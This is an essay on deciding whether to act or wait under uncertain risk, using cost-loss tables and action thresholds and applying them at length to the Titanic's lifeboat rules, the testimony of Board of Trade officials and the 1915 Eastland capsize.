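# Acting or Waiting Under Uncertainty: Why the Titanic and Other Single Cases Do Not Settle Questions of Risk Policy

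## The choice between acting and waiting

When a harm is possible but not certain, the people responsible can act against it or leave things as they are. An intervention, meaning a deliberate step to prevent or reduce the harm, takes money and effort and may do damage of its own. Doing nothing takes no money or effort at first, but leads to large losses if the harm occurs. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a simple way to compare the two using estimates of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how well the intervention would work, and how much money, effort and damage it would involve.

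In public debate, people often argue about whether to act or wait without estimating the likelihoods or costs involved. Suppose a town lies below an old dam, and engineers warn that the dam could fail in the coming winter. One councillor wants to lower the reservoir and says "remember the Titanic", the liner that sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats for the people aboard. Another recalls the year when the town prepared for a flood that never came, and wants to leave the dam alone. Neither councillor has said how likely the dam is to fail or what lowering the reservoir would cost, and nobody can work out those figures from the two stories.

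### The cost-loss table

Four quantities describe the stakes. C is the cost of the intervention. H is any side harm that the intervention does. L is the loss if the harm comes and nobody has acted. The last, e, is the share of that loss that acting would prevent, from 0 for a useless remedy to 1 for a perfect one. The town can act or wait, and the dam, left alone, would either fail or hold, which makes four combinations:

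| | The harm would come | The harm would not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | C + H + (1 − e)L | C + H (false alarm) |
| **Wait** | L (miss) | 0 |

A false alarm is acting against a harm that would not have happened, and a miss is failing to act against one that does. The first councillor's story is about a miss and the second's is about a false alarm. Unless its forecasts improve, a town can have fewer of one only by accepting more of the other. If it lowers the reservoir at every faint warning, it will seldom miss, but it will be needlessly short of water in many winters.

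Meteorologists have used a simpler version of this table since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay C to avoid a loss L entirely, with no side harm. On days when the chance of bad weather is q, protecting costs C and not protecting costs qL on average, so the user should protect whenever q is greater than C/L. The few studies of real users put this ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If the chance of harmful weather is 5%, the raisin grower should therefore protect the crop, but the road authority should not grit the roads. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from NOAA's US weather service, concludes that users with large losses relative to their costs have reason to act even on a small chance.

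### The action threshold

Few interventions work perfectly and harmlessly, so the fuller table is the more useful one. Let p be the probability that the harm comes if nobody acts. The expected cost of an option is its average cost over many such situations, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For acting, that is

C + H + p(1 − e)L

because the town pays C and H whatever happens, and the unprevented part of the loss falls on it with probability p. For waiting, the expected cost is

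pL

Acting is cheaper when C + H + p(1 − e)L is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C + H < peL, and dividing by eL gives

**p > (C + H) / (eL)**

The right-hand side is the action threshold: the probability of harm above which an intervention has a lower expected cost than inaction.

Suppose that lowering the reservoir costs 2 million, that a dam failure would do 100 million of damage, and that a lower reservoir would prevent 80% of that damage. With no side harm, the threshold for acting is a failure chance of 2 / (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. If the engineers put the chance of failure at 3%, waiting has an expected cost of 3 million and acting has one of 2.6 million (the 2 million, plus a 3% chance of the remaining 20 million in damage), so the town should act. If the lower reservoir would also leave farms short of water the next summer, at a loss of 1 million, the threshold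 rises to 3 / 80, or 3.75%. The chance of failure is still 3%, but acting now has an expected cost of 3.6 million, compared with 3 million for waiting, so the town should leave the dam alone.

H can be an expected loss as well as a certain one. A remedy with a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing 100 million of damage has an expected side harm of 1 million, which raises the threshold as much as a certain loss of 1 million would. A weak remedy also raises the threshold. With no side harm but e at 0.4, the threshold is 5%. If C + H is larger than eL, the threshold exceeds 100%, and the intervention would not be worth its cost even if the harm it is meant to prevent were certain.

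A sound policy against rare and severe harms has a low threshold for acting, so it will mostly produce false alarms, which people find hard to accept. Suppose the town lowers the reservoir in forty winters, each with exactly a 2.5% chance of dam failure, and suffers no side harm. Without this step, the dam would have failed in one of those winters on average. The town spends 80 million to prevent an average of 80 million in damage, so it breaks even, with thirty-nine false alarms.

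Doctors have derived the same rule in a different way. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a well-known model by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. For the dam with its summer shortage, the net harm of a needless intervention is 3 and the net benefit of a needed one is 80 − 3, or 77, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 77/3), which is again 3.75%. Thresholds in clinical practice cover nearly the whole range. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, since it kills quickly, but want to be close to certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

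The threshold also depends on values. In the medical work, Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it compared with the consequences of the disease. If the townspeople consider a summer without water twice as bad as its cost in money, H becomes 2 and the threshold becomes 5%. Two councillors can therefore agree on every fact about the dam and still reasonably disagree about whether to act.

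Richardson names two of the formula's strong assumptions: that a single number can express each consequence, and that the user cares only about average expense over the long run. The second suits a road authority that makes the same decision every frosty night. It suits a town much less well if one failure would destroy it, because the town would not survive to benefit from the long-run average. Such a town has reason to act at a probability somewhat below the calculated threshold. The formula also assumes that the town cannot postpone the decision. If it can wait a month for a better survey and still act in time, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, which the simple table leaves out.

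### Inaction is an option too

The zero in the table's bottom right corner applies only if the harm does not occur. Before anyone knows whether it will, the expected cost of waiting is pL. For a 3% chance of losing 100 million, that is 3 million, which is more than the cost of lowering the reservoir. This expected cost is easy to leave out of a budget because no one is billed for it.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules with weak and strong forms. The weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong forms, such as the Wingspread statement of 1998, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that raises threats of harm. In a well-known critique, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues that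 the strong form, applied consistently, rules out every option, because acting and not acting both create some risk. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses relative to the present more keenly than forgone benefits, so they notice the risks of something new more than the risks of going without it.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that this is a caricature. On Sachs's reading, the strong principle requires firms to research the dangers of their products before any harm occurs, but it doesn't demand an end to all risk or ignore trade-offs. The Wingspread statement gives this reading some support. A passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls for an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". The two sides still disagree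 about who should bear the burden of proof, but neither seems to defend treating inaction as harmless.

Psychologists have looked for a general omission bias, which Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, define as a preference for harm caused by omissions over equal or lesser harm caused by acts. They note that other researchers have sometimes found the opposite, a bias towards action. A meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of a little under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error and some sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* finds no convincing evidence that a general omission bias affects whether people vaccinate. Its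 respondents seemed to choose whatever they expected to regret least, which led some towards the vaccine and others away from it. The evidence is therefore better for a bias in judging others than for one in choosing. A bias in judging others may still affect policy, since officials who expect more blame for a harmful intervention than for a harmful delay have a motive to delay.

### Risk and uncertainty

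All of this assumes that someone can estimate p. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) drew the standard distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past records, as insurers do with house fires. Under uncertainty, no such group exists, usually because the situation is close to unique. More loosely, risk means that the probabilities are known or agreed, and uncertainty means that they are not.

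Knight wrote that this distinction makes no difference to the conduct of someone who faces one isolated case, because that person turns a personal opinion into something like odds and acts on them as if they came from records. A single decision-maker can therefore use the threshold under uncertainty, but people who have to decide together run into difficulty when their private odds differ.

Even then, the threshold can narrow the disagreement, because the council can calculate it without knowing p. If the town's engineers give estimates from 5% to 30%, all of them are above 3.75%, and the council can lower the reservoir without settling who is right. If the estimates range from 1% to 10%, the disagreement affects the decision, and a better survey may be worth paying for. For cases where nobody can defend even a range, decision theorists have proposed rules that do not use probabilities.

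### Examples and missing proof

A counterexample is one case that contradicts a general claim. If someone says that no dam of this design ever fails, one failure refutes the claim. It does not refute the weaker claim that such dams rarely fail, or prove that this dam will. The sinking of the Titanic likewise refutes the claim that a great modern ship cannot sink, but it provides little evidence about the safety of a reservoir. Textbooks have long described the opposite mistake of building a general rule on too few cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* finds it in a French logic manual of 1662.

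In an argument from ignorance, someone infers that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Examples are "Nobody has shown that the dam is unsafe, so it is safe" and "Nobody has shown that the dam is safe, so it will fail". The inference is sometimes reasonable. *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) discusses a thorough FBI investigation that finds nothing against a suspect. That result is some reason to think the suspect is innocent, because such a thorough search would probably have found evidence if there were any. But if an inspection of the dam could not have detected a crack, finding none is very little reason to think the dam is safe.

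Hinton also distinguishes between believing that a danger is real and acting as if it were, which arguments about danger often confuse. The philosopher Douglas Walton had written that if you do not know that a gun is unloaded, you infer that it is loaded. Hinton objects that you infer only that it might be, and act accordingly. The threshold explains why that is sensible. Pointing a gun at the ground takes almost no effort and a mistake could kill someone, so a minute probability that the gun is loaded is enough. Similarly, a council that lowers the reservoir at a 3% chance of failure can still believe that the dam will very probably hold. The council never claimed that the dam would fail, so its lack of proof that the dam will fail is no objection to its decision.

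### Good decisions with bad outcomes

If the right choice depends on probabilities, it will sometimes turn out badly. Suppose the chance of failure is 1%, the threshold for acting is 2.5%, and the council waits. If the dam then fails, the council still made the better choice given what it knew.

People find this hard to keep in mind when they know how a decision turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Even if only survivors gained the five extra years, patients would live an average of 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05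 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The average gap across seven such pairs of cases was 0.70. Twenty students are a small sample, but a preregistered replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the effect again.

Outcomes still provide some evidence about decisions. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a bad result can suggest a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that it can help correct the probabilities used in later, similar decisions. They compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where the player learns a little about the remaining cards from each draw. If a failure that was given a 1% chance occurs, the next council should ask whether that estimate was right.

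Eight cases illustrate these difficulties. The lifeboat rules before and after the Titanic concern how probable a disaster must be before a precaution is worth taking, and later appeals to the sinking raise the question of what one example can prove. The decision to launch Challenger depended on who bore the burden of proof. In the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the remedy itself did harm, while the asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how valuable waiting can be. With greenhouse gases, governments had to choose without agreed probabilities. The year 2000 bug is the best-known warning that seemed to fail, and the dispute over advanced AI involves most of these problems at once.

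## Lifeboat rules before and after the Titanic

The liner Titanic struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic late on 14 April 1912 and sank at 2.20 the next morning. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry (1912), led by the judge Lord Mersey, put the number of deaths at 1,490. Its *Findings of the Court* list 2,201 people aboard (1,316 passengers and 885 crew) and lifeboat places for 1,178. Later counts, according to Lloyd's Register, raise the number aboard to 2,228. The steamship Carpathia picked up 712 survivors, one of whom died before the ship reached New York. The Titanic had more lifeboats than the law required, but it could lawfully have carried 3,547 people, two-thirds of whom would have had no place in a boat.

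The officials who had not changed the law explained their reasons to the inquiry within weeks of the sinking, as did colleagues who had advised them differently. Their testimony lets readers judge the decision by what people knew before April 1912.

### A scale that stopped at 10,000 tons

The Board of Trade, the government department in charge of merchant shipping, set the number of lifeboats a ship had to carry by its gross tonnage, a measure of its enclosed volume. The inquiry's *Board of Trade's Administration* traces the history. Under an Act of 1855, an emigrant ship with 1,200 people aboard had to carry boats for only 216 of them. A committee of the Board's own officers, which began work in 1886, called such provision "quite inadequate". In 1887 a committee of the House of Commons wanted every seagoing passenger ship to carry enough boats and other gear to save everyone aboard in moderate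 weather.

The table that the Board brought into force in 1894 was less demanding. The required number of boats rose with tonnage, but the top category was "10,000 and upwards". Every ship in that category needed 16 boats under davits, the small cranes used to lower them, with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. If those boats could not hold everyone on an emigrant ship, it had to carry additional boats or rafts with three-quarters of that capacity. This brought the total to 9,625 cubic feet, enough for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each.

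The largest liner afloat in 1894 was the Lucania, of 12,952 tons. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons, but the law still required 962 lifeboat places. The growth of ships explains only part of the shortfall. According to the *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell*, the Board's assistant secretary, the Lucania was certified to carry 1,857 people, so the law required places for about half of them. The Board had accepted from the start that a big liner would lack lifeboat places for many of the people aboard. By 1912 the legal minimum for the largest ship had fallen to 27% of the people it could carry.

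Howell said that the Board looked at the table again in 1904, when three liners of more than 20,000 tons were in service, and left it as it was. By 1910 the Titanic's sister ship, the Olympic, was under construction at 45,000 tons, and a member of Parliament asked why it would have only 14 lifeboats. In February 1911 the Board asked its principal officers in Liverpool, London and Glasgow to draft a longer table. Its chief ship surveyor, Archer, drew up another, and in July an advisory committee of shipowners, seamen, underwriters and shipbuilders reported. Captain Alfred Young, who had answered for Liverpool, became the Board's nautical adviser that September and prepared a revised scale, which the inquiry printed as *Proposed Extension of Boat Scale*. For a ship of the Titanic's size, these schemes work out as follows:

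| Scheme | Places | Places if the ship's watertight compartments earned relief |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of 1894 | 962 | 756 |
| London officer, 1911 | 1,662 | – |
| Glasgow officer, 1911 | 1,697 | 970 |
| Liverpool officer (Young), 1911 | 1,907 | – |
| Archer, 1911 | 2,493 | 1,750 |
| Advisory committee, July 1911 | 1,452 | 830 |
| Young's revised scale, early 1912 | 1,382 | – |
| *Boats the Titanic carried* | *1,178* | |

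The right-hand column comes from a widespread belief that a well-divided hull could replace lifeboats. Sir Alfred Chalmers, Young's predecessor as nautical adviser, chose the Glasgow scale to send to the committee. He also suggested that ships with approved compartments should need no additional boats, which produces the figure of 970. The committee went further in its *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*. It doubted whether a ship could take more davits, and it would have exempted ships with good compartments and wireless from carrying the additional boats.

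Before acting on that report, the Board wanted to settle how deep a lifeboat could be relative to its breadth, because a deep, narrow boat could satisfy a rule about volume without safely holding the people it was meant to carry. Experiments took up the autumn. Howell ordered a reply to the committee on 4 April 1912 and, as he told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, sent it on the 16th, the day after news of the sinking arrived. The delay probably made no difference to the Titanic, which already had 1,178 lifeboat places. If the Board had adopted the committee's report the day it came in, the legal minimum for the ship could have been 830.

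### Carlisle's davits

The original design of July 1908 for the Olympic and Titanic had fewer lifeboats than the finished ships. By the time the Titanic sailed, the share of its full complement with a place in a lifeboat had risen by about 39%. This contradicts a popular story that the builders planned boats for everyone and the owners, the White Star Line, struck them out. *Titanic's Lifeboats* (Chirnside, 2019) traces one form of the story to a 1997 book, which reproduced a shipyard notebook listing places for 3,538 people, with a line through an adjoining page. The notebook records the boats that the builders added to the Olympic after the disaster.

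Alexander Carlisle, who managed the shipbuilders Harland and Wolff until June 1910, drew up a plan for more boats. He proposed davits that could each work four boats, and his plan showed 64 boats. In the *Testimony of Alexander Carlisle*, he said that the owners approved the davits and that he ordered them in January 1910, after a four-hour meeting in which the subject took up five or ten minutes. Nobody settled how many boats the davits would hold. Carlisle thought the owners were "entirely waiting to see what the Board of Trade would require". The White Star chairman said in the *Testimony of Joseph B. Ismay* that he did not recall a plan for more than 40 boats.

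Carlisle's testimony is weak evidence of a firm warning. He told the inquiry that he had thought the ships had too few boats, but in the Limitation of Liability Hearings, the American lawsuit over compensation, he said he had formed no conclusion about the right number. He had joined the advisory committee two days before it finished and signed its report, although he considered it unsatisfactory. So did the seamen's leader Havelock Wilson, according to the West Coast Times' *The Titanic Inquiry* (1912). The davits are better evidence than his recollections. They show that two years before the sinking, a leading builder thought a liner could handle far more than 16 boats, and the owners were willing to fit the equipment for them.

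### Chalmers's reasons

Chalmers had advised the Board from 1896 to August 1911. In the *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers* he gave seven reasons for leaving the table unchanged. Four were reasons to think a disaster unlikely: the trade's safety record, stronger ships, agreed shipping lanes and wireless. He also thought the boats would be hard to handle and would need crew who would otherwise be idle. His last reason was that shipowners were already doing more than the law required.

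His first argument was that Atlantic travel was the safest in the world, and he thought it wrong for a government department to regulate it while its record was clean. The Hawera & Normanby Star's *The Titanic* (1912) reported a White Star manager's testimony that the line carried 2,179,594 passengers from 1901 to 1911 and lost two lives. Official tables in Hansard (1912), the record of Parliament, show 31 passengers lost in ships that foundered or went missing in the three years from 1902–3.

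But the passengers on a ship tend to live or die together, so two million safe passengers are much weaker evidence than two million independent safe trips would be. If an average crossing carried 1,000 passengers, which is only a guess, the White Star figures cover about 2,200 crossings. That many crossings would quite likely pass without a catastrophe if the chance of one were 1 in 10,000 per crossing, and would still do so one time in twenty if the chance were 1 in 730. The record therefore ruled out a high risk but did not show whether the risk was small or very small. Much of the record also came from smaller ships than the Titanic.

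The safety record was also not as clean as Chalmers suggested when he claimed "absolute immunity from loss always". The French liner La Bourgogne had sunk after a collision in 1898, with more than 500 deaths, and the Danish emigrant ship Norge had struck a reef near Rockall in 1904, with more than 600. His claim holds better for British liners, but foreign liners faced the same dangers at sea. White Star's Republic sank after a collision in 1909, though wireless brought help and boats carried nearly everyone to other ships. That sinking added little to the count of lives lost, but it showed that a modern liner could sink.

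Stronger hulls, separate lanes and wireless were all sensible reasons to lower the estimated chance of disaster. But Chalmers had not checked very closely whether hulls were stronger. In the *Testimony of Sir Alfred Chalmers, cont*, he conceded that the Board had given no special consideration to watertight subdivision since a report of 1891. The Titanic's owners had also never asked the Board to approve the ship's compartments.

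The argument also had a weakness that officials could have noticed at the time. Compartments and wireless make a disaster less likely, but they also make boats more useful when one happens. The committee of 1886 had thought boats of little use in mid-ocean unless help was near, and wireless could now summon help. The Commons committee of 1887 had written that lifesaving gear depended heavily on bulkheads, the walls between compartments, to keep a damaged ship afloat long enough. In the terms of the cost-loss table, the improvements lowered p and raised e, the share of the loss that boats could prevent, but Chalmers counted only the fall in p.

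Chalmers's practical objections were stronger. He thought 16 boats, plus the supplementary ones, were the most that a crew could launch quickly and stow without cluttering the decks. By his estimate, each boat needed two or three trained deckhands, and the Titanic's whole deck department numbered 66. Young calculated that a full ship would need about 63 boats, which would require 126 to 189 deckhands. Training other crew members to help would have been difficult. White Star had offered its firemen, who stoked the boilers, half a day's pay for a boat drill, and they had refused.

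Young shared many of these worries. In the *Testimony of Alfred Young* he described boat crews whose work was a disgrace to the service, and the danger of lowering a loaded boat from a great height beside a rolling ship. In a rough sea, he said, only the boats on the sheltered side might be usable. Yet he concluded that the table needed extending, to at least 26 boats under davits, and insisted he had formed this view many months before the disaster. He wanted enough boats to ferry passengers to a rescuing ship, as had happened with the Republic, but not, as a rule, boats for everyone. The Board's letter of 16 April also rejected the claim that ships could not take more davits, stating that they could if builders knew the requirement before drawing their plans.

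Chalmers's remaining reason, which he called "not the least", was the voluntary action of shipowners. White Star had fitted the Titanic with about a fifth more lifeboat capacity than the law required, and he thought a committee would set a lower figure than the owners would choose themselves. The advisory committee's figure of 830 places supports him on that point. But if Carlisle was right, the owners were waiting for the Board to decide while the Board was relying on the owners. Young also saw a problem with leaving lifeboat numbers to the owners. In a letter of March 1911, which he read out in the *Testimony of Alfred Young, recalled*, he wrote that because the table ended abruptly, the largest ships had an unintended advantage over smaller competitors, which had to provide proportionately more boats.

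The sinking did not change Chalmers's mind. He said it held no lessons because it was extraordinary, and his department guarded against ordinary occurrences. He was mistaking a low probability for a negligible expected loss. He also thought that fewer boats might have saved more people, because officers would have taken care to fill them.

Mersey saw "much force" in Chalmers's explanation but held that it did not justify the delay, because a provision made for ships of 10,000 tons could not still be enough for ships of 45,000. He noted that some owners exceeded the rule and that the Board had itself begun to revise it. The owners' behaviour is weak support, since Chalmers had another explanation for it, that extra boats attracted customers. The revision is much stronger support, because all four officers who drew up scales in early 1911 proposed large increases before the Titanic sank.

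### What the extra boats were worth

None of the witnesses compared the cost of more boats with the chance of needing them. The action threshold makes that comparison. In the following example, the figures are invented and only their relative sizes matter. A liner carries 2,000 passengers and has boats for 1,000. Boats for the rest would cost £500 a crossing in upkeep, extra hands and lost deck space, and in a sinking they would save half of the 1,000 people otherwise without a place. If each life is valued at £5,000, the loss L is £5 million and e is 0.5. With no side harm, the threshold is 500 / (0.5 × 5,000,000), or 1 in 5,000 per crossing.

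The White Star record is compatible with a risk above or below that figure, so it could not show whether more boats were worthwhile. A cautious official could have defended either choice, but not by claiming that the record settled the question.

The value of e is as uncertain as the probability. According to the inquiry's chapter on the *Boats*, the crew lowered 18 boats with an average of about 36 people in each, leaving around 430 places empty. The last of these boats was lowered about a quarter of an hour before the ship sank. Some passengers thought the ship safer than a small boat 65 feet above the water, some women would not leave their husbands, and some officers feared that a full boat would buckle. There had been no proper boat drill. The last two boats floated off as the ship went down and served as rafts. The sea was flat calm, so on a rough night another 40 boats might have saved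 few people without more trained hands. If the extra boats saved only a tenth of those without places, the threshold in the example would rise to 1 in 1,000.

The economist Steven Landsburg has asked whether the passengers would have paid for more lifeboats. In the example, the £500 cost comes to five shillings a passenger, on top of a third-class fare of about £7 or £8. If the chance of sinking is 1 in 5,000, the extra boats lower each passenger's risk of death by 1 in 20,000. A passenger could reasonably prefer to keep the five shillings, and a law that forced the purchase would leave that passenger worse off by their own reckoning. On this view, the deaths do not prove that the ship had too few boats, any more than a house fire proves that the owner should have bought more insurance.

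Landsburg's test is useful because it includes the price, which most accounts of the Titanic leave out, but the answer depends on whether passengers knew what they were buying. Chalmers pointed out that every ship displayed a certificate from which anyone could work out the boat capacity. When Mersey asked whether anyone ever read it, Chalmers replied, "I do not think they ever do." Passengers also had no way to estimate the chance of a sinking, which the Board itself had not estimated. A poor emigrant's refusal to pay may reflect poverty more than the value of the boats, and the 885 crew members bought no tickets.

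### Judging the decision afterwards

Anyone weighing this evidence now knows how the voyage ended, and that knowledge distorts judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes a known outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out, as when they rated Baron and Hershey's physician lower because the patient died.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. Students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who did not know the result put a British victory at 34% on average. Fischhoff told others that the British had won and asked how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. They put a British victory at 57%. The bias also appeared when the reported outcome was false.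 Students told that the Gurkhas had won put that ending at 38%, compared with 21% among those told nothing. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the knowledge still influenced their answers.

Later studies have supported this finding. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of about four-tenths of a standard deviation. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again.

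Baron and Hershey also found outcome bias in gambles for money. Students rated a choice more highly when the rejected option would have turned out badly. The students they asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings still depended on them.

Hindsight makes a collision with ice seem like something Chalmers should have expected, and outcome bias would make his advice look bad even if he had estimated the risk correctly. The best protection against both biases is to rely on documents from before the sinking. By that standard, failing to extend the table was a mistake, because ships had plainly outgrown it and the Board's own experts had advised a large extension in early 1911. Failing to require boats for everyone is harder to condemn. The Commons committee had recommended something close to it in 1887, but none of the schemes of 1911 would have provided places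 for all 3,547 people the Titanic could carry. Archer's scheme came nearest, but it would have required fewer boats on ships with good watertight compartments. He told the inquiry that he had changed his mind about this reduction since the disaster.

### Boats for all

In his *Recommendations* of July 1912, Mersey proposed that ships carry enough boats and rafts for everyone on board, with the requirement based on the number of people rather than on tonnage. He also recommended weekly boat drills, tests for the men who would handle the boats, and an international conference. He would have let the Board of Trade relax the boat requirement where it was impracticable.

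The Board published draft rules that September, and shipowners attacked them at once. Hansard records that in October a member who spoke for the industry told the House of Commons that so many heavy boats on the top deck would make many ships unstable. He said some would need so much ballast, or weight low in the hull, to go to sea that they would run at a loss, and that one new passenger ship could not sail as built if the rule applied to it. He added that under the old rules, 90% of British passenger and emigrant steamers on foreign voyages already had lifeboat places for everyone aboard.

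The speaker had an interest in resisting regulation and argued generally for leaving shipowners alone, but he was right about the physics. Weight high up raises a ship's centre of gravity, and a top-heavy ship leans easily and may fail to right itself. Witnesses at the inquiry had disagreed about how much this mattered for the Titanic. Carlisle called it the serious objection to a full set of boats, while Chalmers thought it no objection at all, but both agreed that ballast could correct it. Sixty boats of about two tons each would have added some 120 tons to one of the largest ships in the world. Much less weight could be dangerous on a small steamer with a shallow hull and several decks of passengers.

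Governments nevertheless moved towards requiring lifeboats for everyone aboard. Britain initiated the first international conference on safety at sea, and delegates from thirteen countries signed a convention in London in January 1914. It barred ships from carrying more people than their boats and rafts could hold, and it set up a patrol to watch for ice. The First World War broke out before the convention could take effect. In the United States, President Wilson signed the Seamen's Act on 4 March 1915. The Act dealt mainly with sailors' working conditions, but it also tied the number of boats and rafts to the number of people aboard.

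Great Lakes operators had warned Congress about this part of the bill. Their steamers had shallow hulls to suit rivers and small harbours, and seldom sailed far from help. The general manager of the Detroit and Cleveland Navigation Company predicted that the extra weight on the upper decks would make some of them "turn turtle".

### The Eastland

The Eastland was a lake excursion steamer of just under 2,000 tons. On the morning of 24 July 1915, it was at its wharf in the Chicago River with about 2,500 people aboard, mostly Western Electric workers and their families on the way to a picnic. It leaned one way and then the other, then rolled onto its side while still tied up. The accident killed 844 people in water about 20 feet deep, a few yards from the shore. The ship rolled over too fast for its lifeboats to be of any use.

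The Eastland had been unstable for years. In July 1904, with about 3,000 people aboard, it had leaned alarmingly to both sides near South Haven, Michigan, and it did so again in 1906 with about 2,500. It needed water in its ballast tanks to stay upright, but its engineers emptied the tanks to cross shallow water. In 1914 new owners had laid concrete over part of the decks, adding perhaps 15 to 20 tons.

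The builders designed the ship for six lifeboats. By July 1915 it carried 11, along with 37 rafts of about 1,100 pounds each, mostly on the upper decks. The owners had added three of the boats and six of the rafts at the start of that month, and inspectors had then allowed the ship to carry 2,500 passengers. The Seamen's Act did not require the owners to add those boats in July, because it would not apply to American ships until November 1915, eight months after its passage. They could have kept the old equipment and carried fewer passengers. The accident is part of the history of both the wider movement for lifeboats after the Titanic and a licensing system that let ships carry more passengers if they had more boats.

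In *Eastland* (1995), the transport historian George Hilton made the fullest case that the boats sank the ship. He argued that the ship had always been close to the limit of stability but had survived a dozen seasons, including trips with full loads. Only the equipment on the top deck had changed, and the picnic was the first fully loaded trip since the last additions. On that account, the ship would have stayed upright that morning without the boats and rafts.

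A federal appeals court, however, held in 1935 that the ship had been seaworthy and that the engineer had failed to fill the ballast tanks properly. Others have blamed the original design, the concrete or the size of the crowd. The weights also suggest some caution about Hilton's conclusion. The 37 rafts weighed about 20 short tons, while 2,500 passengers at 140 pounds each weighed about 175. Since 300 of those passengers would also have weighed about 20 tons, their climbing to a higher deck could have made as much difference as the rafts.

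These explanations are compatible. When a ship is so close to capsizing, each of several things can make the difference, and full ballast tanks might have saved the Eastland even with all its boats aboard. Hilton's comparison with earlier trips makes it likely that the added weight contributed, and plausible that the ship would have survived the day without it. The comparison doesn't show that the boats were the main fault, since the ship had nearly capsized twice before anyone added them.

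The danger of capsizing counts as a side harm of the remedy, which is H in the formula for the action threshold. Suppose the extra boats in the earlier example add a 1 in 10,000 chance per crossing of a capsize that kills all 2,000 passengers. The expected side harm is then £1,000 a crossing, twice the cost of the boats, and the threshold rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,700. For a large liner with ballast to spare, H might be close to zero. For a ship like the Eastland, it could exceed any good the boats might do, particularly on short trips near land. A rule that was right for one ship could therefore be deadly for another, so each ship had to be tested. Carlisle had told the Titanic inquiry that builders test a finished ship for stability and correct any fault with ballast, but nobody tested the Eastland again after its owners added the boats.

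## What one disaster can and cannot prove

People have used the Titanic's lifeboats to argue for nearly opposite policies. In *Self-Correction Mechanisms in the Regulatory System* (1996), the lawyer David Vladeck argued from the outdated lifeboat rule that the public needs strong regulation to prevent such tragedies, and that injured people must also be able to sue because regulators make mistakes. Congress was then considering bills that would have made agencies complete long cost-benefit and risk analyses before proposing a rule. Vladeck thought the bills would delay plainly necessary measures, such as warnings about iron pills that poison children.

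In 2012 Chris Berg, a fellow of the Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, used the same rule to argue against relying on regulators. He called the ship's lifeboat capacity probably "the most iconic regulatory failure of the 20th century" in the opening of his article, which RealClearHistory reprinted as *Sobering Reason for Titanic Tragedy* (2017). In the ending, which the blog A Thousand Nations copied as *A Lesson in Public Choice* (2012), he argued that politicians gain little from updating old laws, and that once a government sets a safety standard, companies tend to meet it and lose sight of its purpose.

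Other writers blame the market. In *The RMS Titanic and its Times*, the engineer Roy Brander takes up the historian Walter Lord's argument that fierce competition led steamship lines to remove safety features that earlier ships had. The literary scholar Stephen Cox, in *The Real Titanic Story* (*The Free Market*, 1999), complains that such accounts turn the sinking into "political parables" about wealth and technology. Chalmers, the Board of Trade's former adviser, thought in 1912 that there was no lesson to draw from it.

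Vladeck and Berg agree on nearly all the facts, including that the Board had failed to update its lifeboat rule. They disagree about what would have happened under a different system, which the Titanic cannot show because it sailed under only one. Choosing between them requires knowing how many boats the owners would have fitted with no rule, or with a stricter regulator. The evidence from the ship is mixed, because White Star exceeded the legal minimum but may have been waiting for the Board to ask for more. Cox points out that after the sinking the Atlantic lines fitted boats for everyone before any law required it, because passengers and crews would otherwise have refused to sail. This is good evidence that companies respond to a danger once everyone has seen it, but much weaker evidence that they would have prepared for it beforehand.

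### The turn away from the iceberg

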